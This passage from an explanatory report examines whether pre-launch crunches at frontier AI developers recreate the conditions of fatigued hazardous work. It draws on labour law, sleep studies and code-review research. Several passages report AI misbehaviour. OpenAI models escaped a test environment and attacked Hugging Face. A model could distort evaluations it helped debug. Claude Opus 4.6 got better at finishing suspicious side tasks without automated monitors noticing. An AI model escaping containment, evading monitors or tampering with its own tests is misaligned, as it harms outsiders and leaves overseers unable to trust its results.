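According to InternetUA, a 2026 Harvard Business School study found that people who finish tasks faster with AI do not necessarily gain free time and often work longer. InternetUA also cites an AI Work Institute finding that some workers saved up to 11 hours a week with AI but spent about 6.5 of them setting up the tools, maintaining workflows and correcting mistakes. That would leave them about 4.5 hours, which their employers could fill with other tasks.

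None of this research measured sleep or errors, and none of it is known to come from a frontier developer. Still, it is a reason to doubt that better AI tools will shorten launch weeks unless the company also reduces the amount of work. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar point to the BBC, saying that "new work emerges".

### A 90-hour week beside other limits

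The table shows how much time long work weeks leave for sleep, first if other needs take 45 hours, as in the ten-person team example, and then if they take only 30, as for someone with a short commute and few duties at home.

| Hours worked per week | Sleep per night, with 45 hours of other needs | Sleep per night, with 30 hours of other needs |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7.6 hours | 8 hours or more |
| 80 | 6.1 hours | 8 hours or more |
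| 90 | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 100 | 3.3 hours | 5.4 hours |

In a 90-hour week, a parent with a commute could sleep about as little as Belenky's five-hour group, while a colleague who lives across the road from the office could get close to seven hours. Two people can therefore report the same hours but differ greatly in fatigue. If the true figure is 75 hours, the parent has 6.9 hours a night to sleep.

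Employers in several of the industries that already limit hours could not lawfully schedule such a week, or could do so only occasionally:

| Workers | Main weekly limit | Would 90 hours comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant operators | 72 hours in any 7 days | no, by 18 hours |
| US truck drivers | no driving after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 in 8 | not if the driver were still driving at the end |
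| US medical residents | 80 hours, averaged over four weeks | yes, if other weeks were shorter |
| Seafarers | at least 77 hours of rest in 7 days | yes, by one hour |

A 90-hour week would have exceeded even the 86 hours that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed under its pandemic exemptions. A medical resident who worked four such weeks in a row would total 360 hours, 40 more than the four-week limit of 320.

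These figures cover different things, so the comparison is only approximate. The truck driver's total includes waiting at a warehouse, and the driver may continue with other work after reaching the driving limit. A resident's hours include nights at the hospital, when the resident may get some sleep. A researcher's 90 hours might include dinner with colleagues or an evening of reading messages at home, which is less tiring than watching a control panel. But the nuclear and trucking rules require rest between shifts, while someone at an AI developer can finish at 4 a.m. and start again at 8.

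### Overtime law in the United States

US federal law does not limit the hours of workers aged 16 or over, as The Asia Business Daily notes. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 instead makes long hours more expensive by requiring employers to pay most workers one and a half times their normal rate after 40 hours in a week. If a worker covered by this rule earns $60 an hour, the last 50 hours of a 90-hour week cost the employer $4,500.

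That deterrent does not apply to most engineers and researchers at AI developers. The law exempts executives, professionals and many computer specialists whose main work is designing, developing or testing software. Salaried employees must also earn at least $684 a week, a threshold set in 2019 and restored by a Texas court in 2024. Computer specialists paid by the hour can qualify at $27.63 or more. California's salary threshold for computer staff is much higher, at roughly $120,000 a year, but frontier developers often pay several times that. Employers therefore owe an exempt engineer no additional pay for the extra 50 hours.

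The exemption also helps explain why so little data on working hours exists. Employers must record the daily and weekly hours of staff who qualify for overtime, but federal rules do not require such records for exempt staff. A developer can therefore comply without knowing how long its researchers worked before a launch. Hourly staff, such as some contractors who label data or review a model's answers, are more likely to qualify for overtime and to have timesheets.

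### Europe's 48-hour week

The Working Time Directive, which limits trainee doctors to an average of 48 hours a week, also applies to most other employees in the European Union. Its rest rules alone require 11 hours off in every 24 and a further day off each week, which leaves at most 13 hours of work a day for six days, or 78 hours a week. A company that followed these rules could not schedule 90 hours week after week, even if its staff agreed to it.

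Researchers may fall under an exception. The directive lets countries lift these limits for people whose hours are not measured or set in advance, or who can set their own. It names managing executives and others with "autonomous decision-taking powers" as examples. The EU's highest court has interpreted the exception narrowly, requiring that it fit all of a person's working time. A scientist who chooses what to study and when might qualify, but an engineer with daily meetings, on-call duties and a fixed launch date has a weaker case.

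The court also ruled in 2019, in a case a Spanish union brought against Deutsche Bank, that employers must have a reliable system for measuring each worker's daily hours. AI developers' European offices should therefore have records of working hours that US law does not require, at least for staff not covered by the exception.

France, where the AI developer Mistral is based, lets employers contract autonomous managers for a number of days a year, normally up to 218, without counting their hours. Daily and weekly rest requirements still apply, so the 78-hour weekly ceiling remains. The European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a separate treaty on social rights, has called weeks of up to 78 hours excessive.

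After leaving the EU, Britain kept the 48-hour limit on average weekly working time, which is usually measured over 17 weeks. An engineer at Google DeepMind in London who worked six 90-hour weeks before a launch could average only about 25 hours a week over the other 11 weeks without exceeding the limit. But employees can opt out of the limit in writing. The rules on daily and weekly rest still apply to those who opt out, although Britain has its own exception for people whose working time is unmeasured.

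### China, South Korea and Japan

Many Chinese technology companies used to expect staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, a schedule known as "996". In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry published example cases that treated the schedule as illegal. In one, a courier company had dismissed a worker who refused to work those hours. Chinese law caps overtime at 36 hours a month on top of a standard 40-hour week. A 996 week totals 72 hours, 32 of them overtime, if breaks count as work, so a worker would pass the monthly cap in the second week.

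The cap on overtime had existed since 1994, well before the decision, and companies had openly exceeded it for years. As with work at sea, a limit on hours does little when employers ignore it and workers fear losing their jobs if they complain.

South Korea caps the working week at 52 hours, including 12 of overtime, but has relaxed this for some research staff. In 2025 its government made it easier for chip companies to let research and development staff work up to 64 hours a week for months at a time, with the workers' consent and official approval. Employers of researchers and software designers may also agree with the workers' representative on a number of hours to count as the time worked, so actual hours can exceed recorded hours without anyone falsifying a record.

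Japan goes further and exempts research and development of new technology from its caps on overtime. Employers must still arrange an interview with a doctor for any such researcher who works more than 100 hours of overtime in a month. Someone working 90 hours a week would reach that level after two weeks. The interview resembles the fatigue assessment at US nuclear plants, but it comes after the long hours instead of before them and is mainly meant to protect the worker's health.

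### Rules written for frontier AI

Laws on frontier AI could fill some of these gaps, since they were written to prevent accidents and misuse. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not limit anyone's hours or require rest before a release decision. It does ask developers to give the people who manage severe risks appropriate resources, including enough staff, and to give model-testing teams adequate time. It also asks for a healthy risk culture.

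The code's wording resembles the accreditation rule requiring hospitals to give residents "manageable patient care responsibilities". A regulator could use the code's wording to question a developer that had an exhausted team test a model, but would have to argue in each case what "adequate" means.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither sets minimum staffing for safety teams or a maximum working week. SB 53 does bar retaliation against employees who assess or manage serious risks and who report, with reasonable cause, that the company is violating SB 53 or creating a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. A tester's complaint that the team had slept five hours a night for two weeks would probably not qualify.

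## Do launch crunches recreate the conditions of fatigued hazardous work?

Launch crunches recreate some of the conditions of fatigued hazardous work, but nobody has publicly traced an error at a frontier AI developer to fatigue. The best-documented cases show deadline pressure more clearly than lost sleep.

Accidents like the Exxon Valdez grounding combined four conditions: staff had lost sleep, they were doing a kind of task that sleep loss affects, their errors could do serious harm before anyone corrected them, and no rested person was checking the work. A crunch, the period of much longer hours before a launch, is dangerous in the same way only if it meets all four. If a rested colleague reliably catches the mistakes, for example, the main remaining danger is that a tired engineer will crash while driving home.

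### Do staff lose sleep?

If the reported 90-hour weeks are accurate, many of the people who build a model or product probably lose sleep in the weeks before its launch. There is much less information about the staff who test models.

For most of the year, long hours at AI developers are more flexible than a pilot's. A researcher who works until 3 a.m. can often sleep until 10, but a pilot who has to report at 5:30 a.m. can't make up for a late night. This advantage largely disappears when a launch has a fixed time in the morning, as OpenAI's Codex launch did.

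Many staff also choose their long hours, but they still need as much sleep, and colleagues can turn the choice into an expectation. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a review of 102 papers, describes a study by Tapia in which employees competed over who could spend the most time at work, and 80-hour weeks became more common. Employees expected free time after each deadline but mostly didn't get it. Recovery from several short nights is slow, so a second crunch soon after the first would start with a team that is already tired.

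Staff may also feel less tired than they are. In another study from the review, Fujigaki and Mori found that engineers' adrenaline rose before a deadline, while their cortisol, which the reviewers treat as a sign of exhaustion, rose after long busy periods. This would fit a team that feels alert until the launch and worn out afterwards, though hormone levels do not measure performance.

### Experiments and records on tired programmers

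The most direct experiment on programmers is small. In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) asked 45 final-year computer science students in Italy to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin, a word game with fixed rules for moving letters. Twenty-three had agreed to stay awake the night before, and 22 had slept normally. Everyone started at 9 a.m. and had 90 minutes.

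The researchers then ran each program through checks that the students had not seen. Programs by the rested students passed an average of 28.6 percent of these checks, and programs by the sleepless students passed 14.4 percent. The second figure leaves out eight students whose reaction tests cast doubt on whether they had stayed awake, but including them barely changes it. The sleepless students also did less work on the program and followed the required method less closely, but neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

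The students chose their own group, so those who volunteered to stay up may have differed from the others, although the two groups had similar skills beforehand. Some of the sleepless group reported only 16 hours awake, which at 9 a.m. would mean they had slept until 5 p.m. the previous day. The students were also novices, and even the rested ones failed most of the checks. "Half as correct" is therefore a rough estimate, and it may not apply to professionals or to the short nights more typical of a crunch.

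A much larger study of everyday life found a smaller effect. As Fucci and colleagues describe it, Althoff and colleagues matched sleep data from wearable devices to the typing and clicks of more than 31,000 people using Microsoft's search engine. One night of less than six hours' sleep slowed people's reactions by up to 4 percent. After two such nights, performance took up to six days to recover fully.

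Eyolfson, Tan and Lam's *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics* examines the records of three open-source projects: the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), PostgreSQL (a database) and the Xorg server (which manages displays). Programmers submit changes in batches called commits, each with a time stamp. The researchers counted a commit as buggy if someone later submitted a fix to the lines it had changed.

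| Project | Buggy commits, midnight to 4 a.m. | Buggy commits, 8 a.m. to noon | Buggy commits, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 29.4% | 22.6% | 25.6% |
| PostgreSQL | 26.5% | 19.8% | 24.3% |
| Xorg server | 24.1% | 18.0% | 20.3% |

Late-night commits were 30 to 34 percent more likely to need a fix than morning ones, and the pattern held for senior as well as junior programmers. Fatigue would produce this pattern, but programmers may also submit their hardest changes late at night, after struggling with them all day. The time stamp also doesn't show how long anyone had been awake, and a volunteer who gets up at noon may be fresh at 1 a.m. In PostgreSQL, the person who submits a change is usually not its author, so the author's tiredness at that hour can't explain the result there. Eyolfson and colleagues declined to speculate about the cause, but suggested that programmers double-check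 what they write after midnight.

### Reasoning, attention and judgement

Lim and Dinges found that sleep loss harms reasoning much less than simple attention, which is a fair argument against treating engineers, who spend much of their time reasoning, like lorry drivers. But the Pig Latin task required reasoning with fixed rules, and correctness still fell sharply. Launch work also includes many tasks that depend on attention, such as watching a new deployment for signs of trouble or reading hundreds of a model's answers to find a few bad ones.

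Deciding whether to release a model requires judgement in a changing situation, which Whitney's experiment on feedback suggests severe sleep loss can impair. Developers publish the grounds for these decisions in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the limits the company had set for its automatic tests of AI research ability. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the danger threshold mainly from staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job at the company.

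As models become too capable for automatic tests to measure, the decision depends more on people noticing that a new model differs from the last one. If those people are in the final days of a crunch, their tasks at least partly meet the second condition.

### Is deadline pressure a better explanation?

Research on rushed software projects mostly measures deadline pressure, not fatigue. Of the papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* that used company records or experiments, nine found that time pressure reduced quality and three found the opposite, two of them with very weak statistics. The reviewers suspect that quality falls because people have less time or use less of it. If they are right, a well-rested team would have the same problem.

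The review also describes an experiment in which Mäntylä and Itkonen put software testers under time pressure. Each tester found fewer defects, but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71 percent more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, although sorting out duplicates would take extra work. So when a test period is short, adding testers may work better than asking the same few to stay up late.

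Developers can release software often without working long hours. In 2011 Mozilla switched its Firefox browser from major releases at least a year apart to one every six weeks. *Abnormal Working Hours* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) used the times of programmers' comments on code changes to see when they worked. Among people with a Mozilla e-mail address, a weekend day had 52.4 percent as many comments as a weekday before the switch and 17.2 percent after it. Night work fell only slightly. The paper cites a study by Khomh and colleagues in which the faster schedule did not increase the number of bugs.

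The release schedule may not be the only reason for the change. Mozilla staff wrote a much larger share of the comments after the switch, so the company may also have had more people to do the work. But smaller, more frequent releases could plausibly reduce crunch, because a feature that misses one release can go into the next one six weeks later. Staff at a developer that announces one large model on a fixed day can't defer unfinished work in this way.

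### Can errors do harm before anyone corrects them?

Software errors are usually easier to undo than an oil spill. A company can often withdraw a faulty version quickly, and it can release new versions to a small share of users first. For most bugs, these are good objections to the comparison with hazardous industries.

Staged release catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 100,000, and the first stage covers 10,000 conversations. The chance of seeing the fault even once is just under 10 percent. At ten million conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily. A developer therefore can't rely on early users to find what its testers missed.

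A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can keep a copy. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes remove the safeguards from models released this way.

Harm can also begin before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that models had broken out of a closed environment during an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perrigo, OpenAI's employees did not know about this for several days. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the attack to models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend,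 to solve hard tasks.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) cites a New York Times report that employees had warned about poor monitoring of tests months before the incident, and that executives put the release schedule first. This is evidence of deadline pressure, not fatigue. But the incident shows that a mistake in setting up or monitoring a test can harm outsiders before anyone corrects it, so the third condition holds for some of the work done during a crunch.

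### Does a rested person check the work?

A frontier developer may have several teams examine a model before its release, whereas the third mate of the Exxon Valdez had no comparable checks. For Claude Opus 4.6, three teams at Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities, and a fourth independently reviewed and criticised their findings. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy then decided whether to release the model. Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested it.

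But a reviewer from another team may be as tired as the people whose work they check, because everyone has the same launch date. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious fault in ten when rested. If their mistakes are independent, one fault in 100 gets past both. If a crunch doubles each reviewer's miss rate to one in five, four in 100 get past both.

A second team is therefore most useful if its members have kept normal hours. Developers do not appear to publish how long their reviewers had slept or been awake before approving a model, so the fourth condition is the hardest to judge from outside.

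### Nine days to test GPT-4o

The clearest report of overworked safety staff concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI presented on 13 May 2024, the day before a Google conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI gave its teams only nine days for safety testing. One source said this forced them to work 20-hour days or longer. Safety staff asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, for more time, and she told them the date could not change.

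A 20-hour working day leaves at most four hours for sleep. Someone who worked 20 hours on all nine days would have accumulated about 38 waking hours above Van Dongen's threshold of 15.8 a day, more than his six-hour sleep group did in two weeks. Three such days would add up to about 13 hours. It is unclear how many people worked 20-hour days, or how many such days they worked in a row.

Testing of GPT-4o was incomplete at launch, although the safety team had preliminarily judged the model safe to release. The source said a safety researcher later found that it seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated this risk as medium, and its policy was not to release any model rated high.

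OpenAI disputed this account, saying that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that a flaw in the later tests had caused the higher rating. Kahn and colleagues confirmed parts of the timeline with several people, but the working hours come from one anonymous source.

If that source is right, some safety staff were almost certainly fatigued. It is much less clear that fatigue caused an error, because OpenAI denies there was one, and even if the later result was correct, rested testers could have missed it in nine days. The case shows deadline pressure and probably fatigue, but it doesn't show that either caused harm.

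The same report describes a dispute over o1, which OpenAI released in preview that September. Some staff thought the model was too inconsistent and not safe enough, and one team was still refining it after the launch. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the release and said the company had evaluated the model rigorously. The dispute was about the release date, so it is evidence only of deadline pressure.

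In April 2025, after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its safety framework, so a similar test result would no longer break the same rule. The EU's voluntary code of practice now calls for adequate testing time, but it does not establish whether nine days would be enough.

### Time pressure in the testing of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has acknowledged that its staff tested Claude Opus 4.6 under time pressure. They used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems. In principle, a model with harmful aims could use this access to distort its results.

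Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent aims, and that it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. The second argument is partly circular, because some of the evidence may come from tests that the model helped to debug. Outside testers and Anthropic's studies of the model's internals provide some protection against that circularity.

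Anthropic was less confident about the future. It warned that while schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The passage describes deadline pressure and doesn't mention hours or sleep. Rested engineers with too little time might accept the same changes. Fatigue could still make the problem worse, because a tired engineer has more reason to accept a plausible fix than to work through it.

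### Does AI-written code turn engineers into monitors?

AI could make human fatigue matter less by both writing and checking code, since an AI reviewer can look for routine faults as well at 4 a.m. as at noon. But as long as people have to approve the result, some of their work changes from writing code to looking for mistakes in code they did not write. When most of the code is good, this resembles a vigilance task, in which a person watches for rare signals over a long time. Such tasks are especially sensitive to lost sleep.

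In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 83 percent said AI agents reduced their workload, but 59 percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. People interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described feeling distant from such code. Each time an agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

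*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) has the best evidence of what reviewers do in practice. It covers 400 people and 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents submitted. As reviewers gained experience with the agents, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22 percent. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

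Reviewers may have learned when they could trust the agents. Approval rates rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is evidence against explaining the rise by improvements in the agents alone. But a higher approval rate doesn't show that more faults got through, and well-rested people can also get used to clicking "approve".

Two studies of code review mention fatigue directly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how heavier review loads lead to fatigue, and then to shallow or missed reviews. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after twice as long writing code. These people may be tired from continuous work rather than lost sleep, in which case a break would help. Both studies rely on self-reports,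 and neither focuses on frontier AI developers.

Workload is at least as large a problem. If a reviewer has an hour for each of six changes a day and AI triples the number of changes, only 20 minutes remain for each. Like the medical residents in ROSTERS, this reviewer could be well rested and still have no spare time. Assigning more of the checking to AI would help with volume, but Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without being noticed by automated monitors.

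Engineers are therefore becoming monitors for part of their day. This is riskier during a launch crunch, when reviewers who have slept badly may face a long queue of AI-written changes.

### Which protections could transfer?

The easiest protection to adopt would be a final check by someone who is rested, since it would affect only a few people. A developer could require that at least one person who approves a release had no part in building the model and has worked normal hours for the previous week. This would prevent a situation like the one on the Exxon Valdez, which had no rested officer to take over.

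US nuclear plants can waive work-hour limits for safety or security but not to meet a schedule, and AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged. A developer could let security staff work through the night to stop an attack but forbid the same hours for a launch. Google's practice of splitting on-call teams between distant time zones could also keep engineers from deploying software during the circadian low.

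A limit on hours would be less useful without more staff or more time. Suppose ten testers work 14 hours a day for nine days, a total of 1,260 hours. If a new rule limits them to ten hours a day, the same work will take either 12.6 days or four more testers. If the developer provides neither, the testers will have to test less of the model or test it faster.

Developers could also schedule slack in advance. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* describes a large software company that added periods with no assigned tasks between stretches of normal development. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. But *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* presents a mathematical model of developers who care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a deadline. In that model, adding slack does not always preserve quality.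 Buffers would probably work best if staff could also report delays without being punished.

Competition makes all of this harder, since a developer that waits may lose attention or customers to a rival. Still, developers choose their launch dates, and Anthropic has recently shown that a leading developer can change its schedule. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

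Anthropic delayed the training to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The 14-day wait is longer than the nine days OpenAI's teams had to test GPT-4o, but it applies to Anthropic's own research, not to a public launch. Neither the delay nor the wait limits anyone's hours, so staff will get more rest only if their managers don't fill all of the extra time with work.
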